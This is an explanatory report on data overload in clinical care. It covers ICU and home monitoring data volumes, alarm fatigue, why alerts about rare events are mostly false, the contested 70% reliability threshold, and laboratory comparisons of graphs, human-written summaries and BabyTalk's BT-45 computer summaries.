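# Data Overload in Clinical AI: When Raw Sensor Data Slows Clinicians and How Software Can Filter It

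## Patient data streams and the meaning of data overload

Data overload in clinical care occurs when added data lowers the speed or quality of clinicians' work because they cannot find, read or interpret what matters in the time available. The data comes from bedside monitors, ventilators, laboratories, sensors that patients wear at home, and electronic health records. Hospitals collect it because a change in breathing, pulse or blood pressure is often among the first signs that a patient is getting worse.

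A server can hold three million readings from one patient without slowing anyone down if nobody has to read them, so volume alone does not cause overload. *Investigating Information Visualization to Combat Information Overload in Electronic Health Records* lists quantity as one of several causes, along with the frequency, complexity and quality of the data and the difficulty of finding anything in them. In *Controlling the chaos*, a study of staff who track infections in patients receiving infusions at home, people with too much to sort through described wasted time, and some said that they or their colleagues had overlooked relevant data.

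### One day in intensive care

When an adult is on a ventilator in an intensive care unit (ICU), electrodes on the chest pick up the heart's electrical activity, a clip on the finger estimates oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen), and a thin tube in an artery measures blood pressure continuously. The bedside monitor displays these signals as numbers and moving traces and sounds an alarm when it detects something abnormal (Andrade, Quinlan et al., 2021, *Augmenting Critical Care Patient Monitoring Using Wearable Technology*). Some patients need more sensors. *From intensive care monitors to cloud environments* (Noteboom, Kho et al., 2024) also lists airway flow, brain activity and the pressure inside the skull among the signals at an Amsterdam hospital.

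At Yale, McPadden, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *Health Care and Precision Medicine Research*, found that patient monitors and ventilators transmit data every one to five seconds. Over 24 hours, an adult's monitor sent an average of about 291,000 signals and a ventilator about 3.5 million. Each average comes from only three samples, and the streams include device settings and identifying details as well as measurements of the body, so the figures are reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

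Very little of the data from patient monitoring equipment reaches the record. A nurse usually writes down one representative value an hour for each vital sign, while the equipment sends 720 to 1,200, according to Muñoz-Bonet, Posadas-Blázquez and colleagues (2023) in *Exploring the clinical relevance of vital signs statistical calculations*. In *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit*, Rogerson (2026) reports that an American children's hospital records vital signs every one to two hours and ventilator settings every four hours. Of 112 Australian and New Zealand units in the survey *Building the future of ICU care*, 59% still used paper for at least part of the record.

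Thinning the data can leave out marked changes in vital signs while keeping errors. *Acute vital signs changes are underrepresented by a conventional electronic health record* (Lowry, Futterman and Gazit, 2022) compared the health record with an automatic data store for 857 children in the first 72 hours after they entered a cardiac ICU following surgery. Of 132 million entries, 0.2% were in the record. The record missed roughly half of the marked changes in vital signs that lasted between 3 and 60 minutes. It also contained 104 of the 329 events that were physiologically implausible, and so probably device or operator errors.

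Even the information that does get through is a lot for one person to absorb. *Quantifying the volume of documented clinical information in critical illness* (Manor-Shulman, Beyene and colleagues, 2008) examined 41,202 patient-days at a children's ICU and found a median of 1,348 new items per patient per day, a figure that later papers keep citing. The daily count rose by 26% between 2000 and 2005, and it was far higher (2,354) for children on machines that oxygenated their blood outside the body. *Volume of Clinical Information Generated in the ICU* (Pierson, 2009) reports that about a third of the items concerned fluid balance, a fifth breathing and ventilation, 17% vital signs and only 6% laboratory results. The count excluded handwritten notes, medication orders, spoken information and the continuous traces. Even so, a 20-minute handover between two nurses had to cover an average of 674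 items from the previous shift, and the doctors' daily round of about 24 patients had to cover 27,559.

These numbers are old and come from one children's unit. *Development of an enhanced scoring system to predict ICU readmission* reports an average of 655 items per patient per day in adult units at two British hospital trusts. There is no standard definition of an "item", so the gap between 655 and 1,348 may reflect differences in counting as much as differences in care. Staff also have to enter much of this data themselves. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Nursing Flowsheet Documentation Burden in Acute and Critical Care* (2018), ICU nurses typed in 633 to 689 entries per 12-hour shift, about one a minute, not counting data that devices filed automatically.

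Doctors seem to use a small part of the available patient data. In *Data utilization for medical decision making at the time of patient admission*, physicians reported on questionnaires which information they had used for each new ICU patient. They identified 51 types of useful information overall, with a median of 11 per admission.

Alarms travel by a separate route. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) describes the system at the Charité hospital in Berlin, which has bedside monitors, screens that each cover two or three patient rooms, and a central station. Nurses and physicians both deal with the alarms, and in a shared room everyone within earshot hears them, regardless of whose patient it is. The central station keeps its alarm log for only 90 days, so the researchers had to copy it regularly to a USB stick.

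### One day at home

A patient at home has fewer sensors and no nurse in the room. Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home*, followed 98 people just discharged from a Copenhagen hospital after an acute illness, about half of them with chronic obstructive lung disease. A chest patch measured heart and breathing rate, a wrist device measured oxygen saturation, and a cuff measured blood pressure every hour. All three sent readings by Bluetooth to a tablet, which forwarded them over the mobile network to a hospital server. The patients reattached the sensors after washing and changed the batteries themselves, and the researchers telephoned or visited daily to check that everything was in place.

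A wearable on the upper arm can produce 43,200 pulse readings, 43,200 oxygen readings and 21,600 breathing rate readings a day, as Zahradka, Geoghan and colleagues (2022) report in *Assessment of Remote Vital Sign Monitoring and Alarms*. They work for the company that makes the device. Their 76 patients wore it for a median of 65% of their time in the programme and took it off about twice a day, so the data has gaps as well as noise.

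The number of alarms such a patient sets off depends heavily on the alarm settings. Zahradka and colleagues divided the recordings into 3,270 four-hour periods and applied different alarm rules to them, varying how often the software checked the readings and how much it smoothed them. Depending on the rule, between 65 and 3,113 of the same periods contained an alarm.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

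Raw data are sensor readings or record entries that have not been selected, interpreted or ranked. For example, a column of oxygen saturation values is raw data, while "saturation below 88% for the past ten minutes" is an interpretation of those values.

An alarm is a signal from a monitoring device that a reading has crossed a limit or that the device has a technical fault. An alert is a message from any software that prompts a clinician to notice or do something. Alarms are therefore one type of alert, and pop-ups about drug allergies are another.

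An artefact is a reading caused by movement, a loose sensor or interference rather than by the patient's condition. For example, a monitor may show a heart rate of 180 because the patient is brushing her teeth. If this artefact triggers an alarm for a racing heart, the alarm is a false alert, which is an alert for a condition that is not present. If the software discards the reading, the artefact does not lead to a false alert.

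A non-actionable alert requires no change in care, whether it is true or false. For example, if a patient's oxygen saturation drops for twenty seconds as they turn over in bed, the alarm is correct but clinicians don't need to do anything. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* finds that most projects to reduce alarms have targeted technically false ones, not those that are true but non-actionable.

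Researchers define "actionable" alarms differently. Klopfenstein and colleagues, adapting the international standard for medical alarms, count an alarm as actionable only if staff intervene against a physiological decline within a set time; going to assess the patient does not qualify. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* counts any alarm that warrants a clinician's input or a conversation with the patient. An alarm can be actionable under only one of these definitions, so any percentage of "actionable alarms" given without a definition calls for caution.

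Alarm fatigue is a slower or less frequent response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. The same effect with other alerts is called alert fatigue. In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many did not formally define the term. Their working definition adds sensory overload and emotional strain. Most of the studies that tried to measure fatigue used questionnaires. A high score is weak evidence of slow response, because a nurse can feel worn out by alarms and still answer them promptly.

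Three more terms describe how well a system picks out real events. Sensitivity is the share of real events that it flags, specificity is the share of event-free cases that it leaves unflagged, and positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that correspond to a real event. Suppose software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity monitors a ward for 1,000 four-hour periods, 10 of which contain a real deterioration. It flags 9 of those 10, along with 99 of the 990 uneventful periods. Staff therefore receive 108 alerts, of which 9 are real, for a positive predictive value of about 8%. On a sicker ward, where 100 of 1,000 periods contain a deterioration, software with the same sensitivity and specificity has a positive predictive value of 50%.

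### What an intelligence layer decides

An intelligence layer is the software between data sources and clinicians that determines what to show, to whom, when and in what form. It could be a few if-then rules or a language model that writes summaries. The idea overlaps with clinical decision support. *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), defines this as any system designed to improve clinical decisions. Designers in that field use a checklist called the "five rights", which include the right person, format, channel and time in the workflow, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ECRI Partnership Whitepaper on Alert Fatigue* (2021).

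Suppose the wrist sensor of a patient at home reads 86% oxygen saturation. The software first has to clean the signal, which means determining whether the reading reflects the patient's condition or a sensor error. Sigvardt and colleagues kept the highest value in each five-minute window to reduce the effect of movement, but this method can remove a real two-minute dip as well as false ones. The choice of statistic matters a great deal. Muñoz-Bonet and colleagues compared automatic hourly figures with nurses' charts for 32 children. The median heart rate matched the nurses' values almost exactly, averaging 107 beats a minute. For breathing, the hourly maximum averaged 44 breaths a minute, compared with the nurses' 23, because it included movement artefacts.

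Next, the software filters readings by importance. Under the Copenhagen rules, it sends an alert only if saturation stays at or below 92% for an hour, 88% for ten minutes, 85% for five minutes or 80% for one minute. Our patient's 86% would have to persist for ten minutes. In the stored recordings, artefact removal reduced the median from 74 alerts per patient per day to 67, and the severity and duration rules reduced it to 5. Most of the reduction therefore came from ignoring true readings that seemed unimportant, which is riskier than ignoring noise. Three patients had a serious adverse event during monitoring or within a day of its end. In the 24 hours before the event, the unfiltered system would have produced 17, 22 and 34 alerts for these patients, and the filtered one 0, 3 and 8. Three patients are too few to show how often filtering hides a warning, and some of the removed alerts may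 have been unrelated to the events.

The software must then select who receives the alert. An audible ICU alarm reaches everyone within earshot. Andrade and colleagues discuss wearable vibrating displays that would silently alert the nurse caring for that patient. For someone at home, the alert might go to an on-call nurse, the family doctor or the patient.

Choosing when to send a message means deciding whether it can wait. An interruptive alert, unlike a line on the morning list, stops the clinician's work until somebody answers it. Timing also includes deciding when to repeat an alert, and the Copenhagen system would do so after ten minutes if the problem persisted.

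The last decision is how to display the information. Monitors have mostly shown one number or wave per sensor and left the clinician to combine them, as Gasciauskaite, Lunkiewicz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human-centered visualization technologies for patient monitoring are the future*. Their hospital in Zurich developed an alternative called Visual Patient, an animated figure that breathes out a larger or smaller cloud depending on the carbon dioxide reading. Software could also display the information as a written sentence or a coloured icon.

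### Measuring clinicians' productivity

Task time, the simplest measure, is how long a defined job takes. *Usability Challenges in Electronic Health Records* cites log files in which duplicated chart entries added 11.6 minutes to a nurse's 12-hour shift. Errors are wrong readings, diagnoses or treatments. Missed events are real changes in a patient that nobody noticed. Response time is the time between an alert and the clinician's action. NASA-TLX is a questionnaire in which people rate the workload of a task they have just done, with higher scores meaning a heavier load. Researchers can also estimate workload from the record system's logs by counting how often a clinician switches between tasks, though *Emerging Domains for Measuring Health Care Delivery With Electronic Health Record Metadata* warns that many interruptions happen away from the computer.

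Measures of how much information people take in and how heavy they find the workload sometimes agree. In one experiment that Gasciauskaite and colleagues review, 32 participants took in nine vital signs with Visual Patient and five with an ordinary display in the same amount of time. They rated the workload at 60 with Visual Patient and 76 with the ordinary display.

A change in how clinicians receive data can improve one outcome and worsen another. A doctor who reads a summary instead of the full record may finish sooner but miss whatever the summary left out. Andrade and colleagues describe a study in which ten engineering students detected signals better with a vibrating armband than with sound alone, but nine of them complained of discomfort. Zahradka and colleagues found that more frequent readings led to earlier detection but also to more alarms, so a ward could miss fewer events, but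 its staff could be interrupted more often.

Response time is especially easy to misread because it can be measured only for alerts that were sent. If software suppresses nine in ten alerts, staff may well answer the rest faster, which would improve the average even if some of the suppressed alerts mattered. That average would not include the Copenhagen patient for whom filtering removed every alert on the day before a serious event.

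## Why more data can lower performance

Most explanations of data overload start from working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using. It usually has room for five to nine items, as Gasciauskaite and colleagues note, and a conventional monitor can fill it quickly. A nurse who has just read one patient's heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, breathing rate and temperature is holding five items before comparing any of them with the values from an hour earlier. If this account is right, performance should fall when more information arrives than working memory can hold, and combining several readings into one pattern should help even if the amount of underlying data stays the same.

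The limit seems to depend on the person and the shift. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, interviewed 27 intensive care nurses at three teaching hospitals in southwest China. Nurses new to the unit sometimes missed an alarm right beside them or dropped what they were doing for every alarm. With experience, they learned to judge from the tone and the patient's condition which alarms could wait. Night shifts, poor sleep and a lack of support could still overload them, and one nurse said she silenced an alarm that kept repeating. Another recalled that a patient's blood pressure dropped while a colleague had her back turned and the alarm was already silenced.

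The researchers chose cognitive load theory as their framework before they began, so these accounts illustrate the theory more than they test it. They also did not time anyone's responses. Still, if overload depends on experience, sleep and support as well as on alarms, the number of alarms that causes it will differ from nurse to nurse.

### The inverted U

Management researchers describe this problem with a curve shaped like an upside-down U. As people receive more information, their decisions improve up to a point and then rapidly get worse. Eppler and Mengis (2003), in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, trace the curve to work by Schroder, Driver and Streufert in 1967. Before the peak, each new item helps answer a question. After it, people stop using new information in the decision, lose track of their priorities and find it harder to recall what they read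 earlier.

The curve predicts a peak but not its location, because Eppler and Mengis draw it without numbers on either axis. The 97 articles they reviewed come from accounting, marketing, information systems and organisation science, not hospitals. They call the curve controversial but conclude that it has been confirmed.

In experiments that varied the amount of information, Jacoby and colleagues reported that shoppers' product choices got better and then worse as information increased, though Malhotra and others disputed this. Hahn and colleagues later found this pattern only under time pressure, while more information kept improving decisions made without time pressure. In a simulated production task, Chervany and Dickson (1974) found that people with more raw data made costlier decisions than others but were more confident in them, so asking staff whether they are coping may not reveal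 overload.

Hahn's result fits another definition that Eppler and Mengis review, in which overload occurs when processing the information takes longer than the time available. This definition is more useful on a ward than the curve, because a manager can estimate both times. It also explains why the same chart might help a doctor prepare for a morning round but hinder them during a cardiac arrest. Some of the reviewed authors add that novel, ambiguous or complex information takes up more capacity than familiar information, and Schroder and colleagues thought a fairly high load could raise people's capacity, up to a point. The peak of the curve may therefore move as staff gain practice.

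### Three diagnoses of overload

"Too much data" can describe different problems. Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998) distinguished three of them in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, a report for the US Air Force that drew on earlier studies of space mission control, cockpits, nuclear power plants and operating rooms.

One explanation for data overload is clutter, meaning that the screen shows too many things. Woods and colleagues think that removing some of them has largely failed as a remedy, partly because data taken off one screen usually ends up on another, where people have to go looking for it. A worse problem is that the designer must decide in advance what is unimportant. A hospital might hide the breathing rate trend because staff rarely open it, but that trend may be the most important thing on the chart for a patient who has just had a large dose of morphine, which can suppress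 breathing. Woods and colleagues cite a nuclear accident scenario that is hard for operators because the critical reading is one that usually doesn't matter.

Overload can also be a workload bottleneck, in which there are more items than anyone can examine in the time available. The remedy for this kind of overload is to give some of the work to software, which might sort the items, watch for particular changes or send notifications. This can save time, but staff also have to learn what the software does, keep track of what it is doing and notice when it goes wrong. Woods and colleagues found that automation in aviation often added these demands at the busiest moments.

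Woods and colleagues favour the diagnosis that people cannot tell which data are significant, because significance depends on what else is happening. In their best example, a computer alarm with the code 1202 went off during Apollo 11's descent to the moon. The alarm could be trivial or a reason to abort. Mission control had written rules to ignore certain alarms if they occurred once, or if they repeated while the other indicators looked fine, and otherwise to abort. Similarly, a heart rate of 110 means little in a patient who has just walked back from the bathroom, but a great deal in one who had surgery two hours ago and whose blood pressure is falling.

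The remedy for this problem is to organise the data so that relationships stand out, for example by plotting heart rate, blood pressure and drug doses on one timeline next to the patient's usual values. Removing data cannot solve the problem, and neither can faster sorting if the software lacks the context. Woods and colleagues later summed this up as "organisation precedes selectivity".

Woods and colleagues go further and call the search for a maximum rate at which people can process data meaningless, since people reorganise a task as it gets harder. In 1977, an astronomer picked out a possible extraterrestrial signal from a printout full of digits and letters. He could do this because background noise was left blank or nearly blank, each column was a radio channel, and he knew what pattern a source in the sky would make. Someone without that knowledge would have seen only a mass of characters.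 The example shows that layout and expertise can matter more than quantity, though one success is little evidence of how often experts miss things. Woods and colleagues argue from cases, and controlled display experiments are needed to measure how much organisation helps clinicians.

A hospital that misidentifies its problem may make it worse. If nurses can't tell which readings matter, a filter that removes half of them may remove the ones they need to interpret the rest. A better graph won't help much if nurses understand every alert but don't have time to respond.

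### Why most alerts about rare events are false

The earlier ward example showed that the same software has a lower positive predictive value where deterioration is rarer. When events are very rare, even a better detector produces mostly false alerts.

Take software with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and let it carry out 10,000 checks:

| | 1% of checks contain an event | 0.1% of checks contain an event |
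|---|---|---|
| Real events | 100 | 10 |
| True alerts | 95 | 9.5 |
| False alerts | 495 | 499.5 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 16% | 2% |

The false alerts hardly change between the columns, because they come from the thousands of uneventful checks, while the true ones fall by a factor of ten. In symbols, if *p* is the share of checks that contain an event, the positive predictive value is

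sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that warning systems often have a low positive predictive value, even when their detectors are very sensitive and their thresholds are strict.

Better detectors help, but their specificity has to be much higher. For half of the alerts to be true, with sensitivity still at 95%, specificity would have to reach about 99.0% when 1% of checks contain an event and about 99.9% when 0.1% do. Raising sensitivity has almost no effect on the share of alerts that are true, since even 100% sensitivity in the second column would add only half a true alert to about 500 false ones.

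The number of false alerts also depends on how often the software checks a patient, which its designers choose. Software that checks once a minute makes 1,440 checks a day. With a specificity of 95%, it would raise about 72 false alerts a day for a stable patient. Consecutive readings are not independent, so many of these alerts would merge into longer episodes, but the calculation shows how continuous monitoring can produce dozens of false alerts even when the detector's specificity seems high.

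### What the alerts cost in staff time

If 25 patients on a ward each generated 70 alerts a day, close to what the Copenhagen home-monitoring recordings would have produced without severity and duration rules, staff would receive 1,750 alerts a day. If each alert took two minutes to notice, check and deal with, the ward would need about 58 staff hours a day, or two or three people working around the clock on nothing else. With 5 alerts per patient, the total would fall to 125 alerts and about 4 staff hours a day.

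The two minutes per alert is an assumption. A nurse at the bedside may need ten seconds, and a phone call to a patient at home may take ten minutes. At 30 seconds each, alerts on the busier ward would still take nearly 15 hours of staff time a day.

Daily totals also don't show when alerts arrive. If one person answered the 125 alerts and they arrived at random, about one in six would come while that person was still dealing with an earlier one. Alerts also cluster, because a patient who is getting worse tends to set off several alarms together. The busier ward would fall behind even if its alerts were evenly spaced, since a new one would arrive roughly every 50 seconds.

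All of this applies whether the alerts are true or false, because seventy alerts that each need two minutes of a clinician's time take 140 minutes either way.

### How people adjust to unreliable alerts

People learn quickly which alarms are worth answering. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had 138 students do a demanding coordination task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, known as probability matching. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

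Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms works badly if people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25 of 100 alarms are true, someone who answers 25 at random will catch about 6 true ones and miss the other 19. If 75 are true, someone who answers 75 at random will catch about 56 and again miss 19. When only 16% of alerts are true, as in the first column of the table, matching would leave 84% of real events unanswered.

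Unlike those students, nurses can usually check an alarm by looking at the patient or the trace. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant. When participants could not check the alarms, most either followed nearly all of them or ignored nearly all of them, and they ignored them only when half or fewer were true. Once participants could check, most of these extreme strategies disappeared, except with the least reliable alarms.

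Schuler also pooled 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once with the help of imperfect software. As a larger share of alarms were true, people followed more of them without checking and verified fewer. They were equally likely to do either when about 70% of alarms were true. When the software was silent, they were equally likely to trust it or check when its silence was right about 60% of the time. These estimates are rough because only three of the studies supplied data on how often people checked alarms. It makes sense for staff to check more as alerts get worse, but each alert then takes longer to deal with.

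False alarms and missed events should, in theory, damage trust in different ways. In *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) explain Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance. Compliance is a person's tendency to respond when an alarm sounds, and reliance is the tendency to leave the raw data alone while the system is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, so people respond more slowly or not at all. Misses mainly reduce reliance, so people go back to watching the data themselves and have less attention for everything else. A nurse who discovers that the software missed a patient's deterioration may start checking every number again and lose the time the software had saved.

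The evidence that false alarms and misses have cleanly separate effects is mixed. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey that Schuler reviews, cutting the share of true alarms from 90% to 70% made people about 25% less willing to follow alarms without checking. Cutting the share of correct silences from 98% to 93% had an effect of the same size, which suggests that people are more sensitive to misses. But across the studies Schuler pooled, the effects of false alarms and misses did not differ significantly.

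Designers often accept extra false alarms to avoid misses, and *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* partly supports this choice. In that experiment, a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a concurrent task. Rare clinical events produce a much higher ratio. The detector in the table above raises 99 false alerts per missed event in the first column and about 1,000 in the second, so the experiment's result is a poor guide to how such a detector would affect performance.

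### The 70% reliability finding

Below some level of reliability, people would do better without a warning system than with it. Wickens and Dixon (2007) put that level near 70%, and alarm designers have used the number as a rule of thumb since.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues explain where the 70% figure came from in *Separation Management* (2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. By their count, Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people worked with or without an imperfect aid. All participants could see the raw data and knew that the aid made mistakes. Each comparison scored 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, 0 if it made no significant difference, and −1 if it significantly worsened performance, with 2 and −2 for a few more extreme cases. A straight line fitted to the scores against the aid's reliability crossed zero at 70%, with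 a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter rules and used effect sizes instead of scores. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave a similar answer, 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation between comparisons. Worse, all of the harmful effects came from two studies by one research group with very similar flying tasks. Without them, the line would have had no data below zero and nobody could have calculated a crossing point. The participants were mostly students, pilots, drivers and air traffic controllers, working on tasks such as flying, driving and baggage screening, none of which was clinical.

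Many readers will also misread the supposed 70% minimum, which refers to the share of all decisions that the aid gets right, including every time it correctly gives no alert. By this measure, the detector in the table is 95% reliable even where 98% of its alerts are false, and software that never raised an alert would be 99.9% reliable in the second column. Rein and colleagues found the same problem when they assessed a tool that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft. The tool passed comfortably when they counted every correct non-alert, but fell below even the bottom of the confidence interval when they counted none.

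Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between performance and the positive predictive value of alerts, which is the share of alerts that are true. A hospital therefore can't cite this research to require that 70% of alerts be true, or to show that alerts must be useless if only 20% of them are true.

Later experiments make the cutoff even less clear. Onnasch and colleagues had 65 students watch engine gauges while doing two other tasks. Some had no alarm, and the others had one that caught 69%, 75%, 88% or 94% of the faults and gave no false alarms. All four alarms helped students detect faults. However, the least reliable one required more attention and led to poorer relative performance on one of the other tasks, so whether it helped depends on which task one counts. Since 69% lies well inside the original confidence interval, the result qualifies the rule more than it refutes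 it. "Reliability" also has a different meaning here, since it refers to sensitivity, the share of events caught.

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021), aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's detection, but a 60% reliable aid did not. Participants gave all three aids too little weight. This did little harm with the 60% aid, which was barely better than guessing, but they lost much of the benefit of the 96% aid. An aid's value depends on how people use it as well as how often it is right.

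Recent theory suggests that there may not be a fixed minimum for how good an AI must be before it helps. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a person who combines her own judgement with that of an AI but forgets that both draw on some of the same evidence. On a ward, a nurse might notice a fast pulse, then see a risk score that is high because of that pulse and treat it as a second warning, so she counts the pulse twice. If the AI adds little to what she already knew, the harm from double counting outweighs the benefit of the new information. The more the evidence overlaps, the better the AI must be before it helps, and the minimum also depends on how much she trusts it.

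*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes work by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, partly because the radiologists seem to have treated the predictions as independent of their own reading. The same paper cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments across a broader range of tasks, which found that people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that interfaces could help by separating what is new in the AI's advice from what the person already knows. For example, an interface might list the readings that raised a risk score.

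### Three thresholds that are often confused

Saying that clinicians have passed the threshold for overload could mean that there is too much data, that the alerts are too unreliable or that the staff have too little time. Each of these problems can occur without the others. Nurses can manage 5 alerts per patient per day even if every alert is false, though they will soon stop believing them. A ward with 70 alerts per patient per day has too many for its staff to handle, even if all of them are true. A doctor who receives no alerts but has a 400-page chart to read may still miss an important result.

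The time threshold is the easiest to work out, because each ward can calculate it for itself. The ward divides the staff minutes available each day by the number of patients, then by the minutes each alert takes. If the ward of 25 patients has six staff hours a day for alerts and each alert takes two minutes, it can handle about 7 alerts per patient a day. A ward could use that number as an alert budget, a limit set in advance on how many alerts the software may generate. The budget ensures that staff have time to answer the alerts, but the software may still choose the wrong ones.

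The best available estimate of reliability is that about 65% to 70% of all decisions are correct, but this figure is very uncertain and no clinical studies support it. It is nearly useless for rare events, because most of the correct decisions it counts are decisions not to raise an alert.

The volume threshold has the weakest support. Hahn's experiment found that performance rose and then fell under time pressure as information increased, but the participants were making other kinds of decisions, and the fall disappeared when they had enough time. No one seems to have increased the amount of patient data given to clinicians, while holding its quality and the time available constant, and found the point at which performance began to fall. The figure of 1,348 new items a day in the children's intensive care unit described earlier measures only how much data arrived, and no one tested whether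 700 would have been better. Such an experiment would be hard to run on a real ward, because extra alerts usually bring more false ones and always take more time, so volume, quality and available time all change together.

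## Laboratory experiments on raw data, organised displays and written summaries

In a laboratory, researchers can control how clinicians see the same patient's data and compare their decisions without risk to patients. Most of these experiments compare a familiar display, such as a set of graphs or a hospital's standard electronic record, with one or two alternatives. These comparisons can show whether a particular replacement helps, but not how much data clinicians can handle before their performance starts to fall.

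### Graphs and text in neonatal intensive care

Neonatal intensive care units treat newborns who are premature or seriously ill. Their staff usually see heart rate, temperature and other signals as lines on a graph. In 2005, Law and colleagues tested whether a written description would lead to better decisions. They recruited 40 staff, eight from each of five groups: junior, intermediate and senior nurses, and junior and senior doctors. Each participant saw half of the scenarios as graphs and half as text, and chose suitable actions from a list of 18. Two experts had written the texts, each describing about 40 minutes of a baby's data without interpreting the data.

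Participants chose more of the appropriate actions when they read text, but they took about as long with either form, so measuring only speed would have missed the benefit. The five staff groups did not differ significantly, though eight people per group is too few to rule out moderate differences.

Most participants nevertheless said they preferred the graphs, probably in part because graphs were familiar. They may also have preferred them because a graph lets readers look for patterns themselves, while a text contains only what its writer chose to mention. A hospital that bought the display these staff preferred would have bought the one that led to worse choices. The simulated production task described earlier showed a similar gap between how people felt and how well they did.

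Wards could not rely on expert-written summaries because some of those in the 2005 experiment took several hours to write, as Reiter, Gatt and colleagues point out in *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*. Their BabyTalk project, at the universities of Aberdeen and Edinburgh, aimed to generate the summaries with software.

### How BT-45 turned signals into text

BabyTalk's first program, BT-45, summarised 30 to 60 minutes of data at a time. Reiter and colleagues illustrate it with a baby monitored from 13:30 to 14:10. Seven sensor channels each produced one reading a second, which comes to about 16,800 readings. The record also listed events, including a blood transfusion, changes to the baby's oxygen supply and several attempts to insert a line into a vein. The program worked in four steps:

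1. It analysed the signals, using pattern-detection algorithms to find features such as spikes. At one point, a sensor that estimates blood oxygen through the skin gave a reading of 19 kilopascals. This is very high, and the program correctly treated it as an artefact.
2. It grouped related events under medical concepts. Three attempts to insert the line and three removals, all between 13:53 and 14:09, became a single failed procedure. The program also estimated how important each event was and looked for causal links, such as a fall in oxygen saturation that led staff to increase the oxygen supply.
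3. It decided what to mention. Importance and causal links mostly determined the choice, and the program dropped most of the spikes in the oxygen and carbon dioxide readings.
4. It wrote the sentences, choosing the words, grammar and expressions of time.

The resulting five short paragraphs covered the starting values, the overall changes, the transfusion, the fall in oxygen saturation and the staff's response to it, and then the failed line insertion along with several sudden changes in the readings.

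All of BT-45's medical knowledge came from rules and concepts that people had built in. It could describe a failed line insertion because its developers had specified what one looks like. This made its choices easier to trace, but it also meant that the program applied the same criteria for importance to every baby.

### Computer text against graphs and human text

Van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2010), in *When a Graph is Poorer than 100 Words*, compared BT-45's summaries with graphs and human-written summaries. Reiter and colleagues, who describe the method in detail, report that 35 nurses and doctors took part. Each person saw 24 scenarios, eight in each form, and the researchers rotated the forms so that the easy scenarios did not all appear in the same one. Participants had three minutes per scenario to choose from the 18 actions.

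Each person's score was the percentage of all the appropriate actions that they chose, minus the percentage of all the inappropriate actions that they chose. For the baby described above, 4 actions were appropriate, 2 were neutral and 12 were inappropriate. Someone who ticked two appropriate actions and one inappropriate action would score 50% minus about 8%, or about 0.42.

Human text had the highest average score, at 0.39, followed by BT-45's text at 0.34 and the graphs at 0.33. In a scenario with four appropriate actions, each correct tick is worth 0.25, so human text's lead over the graphs equals about one more correct tick in every four scenarios. The scores for BT-45's text and the graphs did not differ significantly. Reiter and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these averages, so it is unclear how large a difference between BT-45's text and the graphs the experiment could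 have missed.

The gaps were largest among junior nurses, and van der Meulen and colleagues suggest that computer-written text might especially help inexperienced staff. That fits the interviews in China, where nurses new to intensive care struggled most to judge which alarms mattered. But the 2005 experiment found no significant difference between staff groups, so the evidence that text especially helps beginners is weak.

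The human summaries may have had an advantage that would not exist on a ward. The medical experts who wrote them had also chosen the scenarios and decided which actions were correct. The researchers had asked the experts to leave out explicit interpretation, but a writer who knows that the right answer is to adjust the monitoring equipment may still be more likely to mention a faulty sensor.

### Why BT-45's summaries fell short

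The overall averages hide large differences between scenarios. Reiter and colleagues broke down the scores by the main action that each scenario called for:

| Main correct action | Human text | BT-45 text |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Take no action | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Remove the breathing tube | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Adjust pressure support for breathing (CPAP) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
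| Adjust the ventilator | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Clear the airway by suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |

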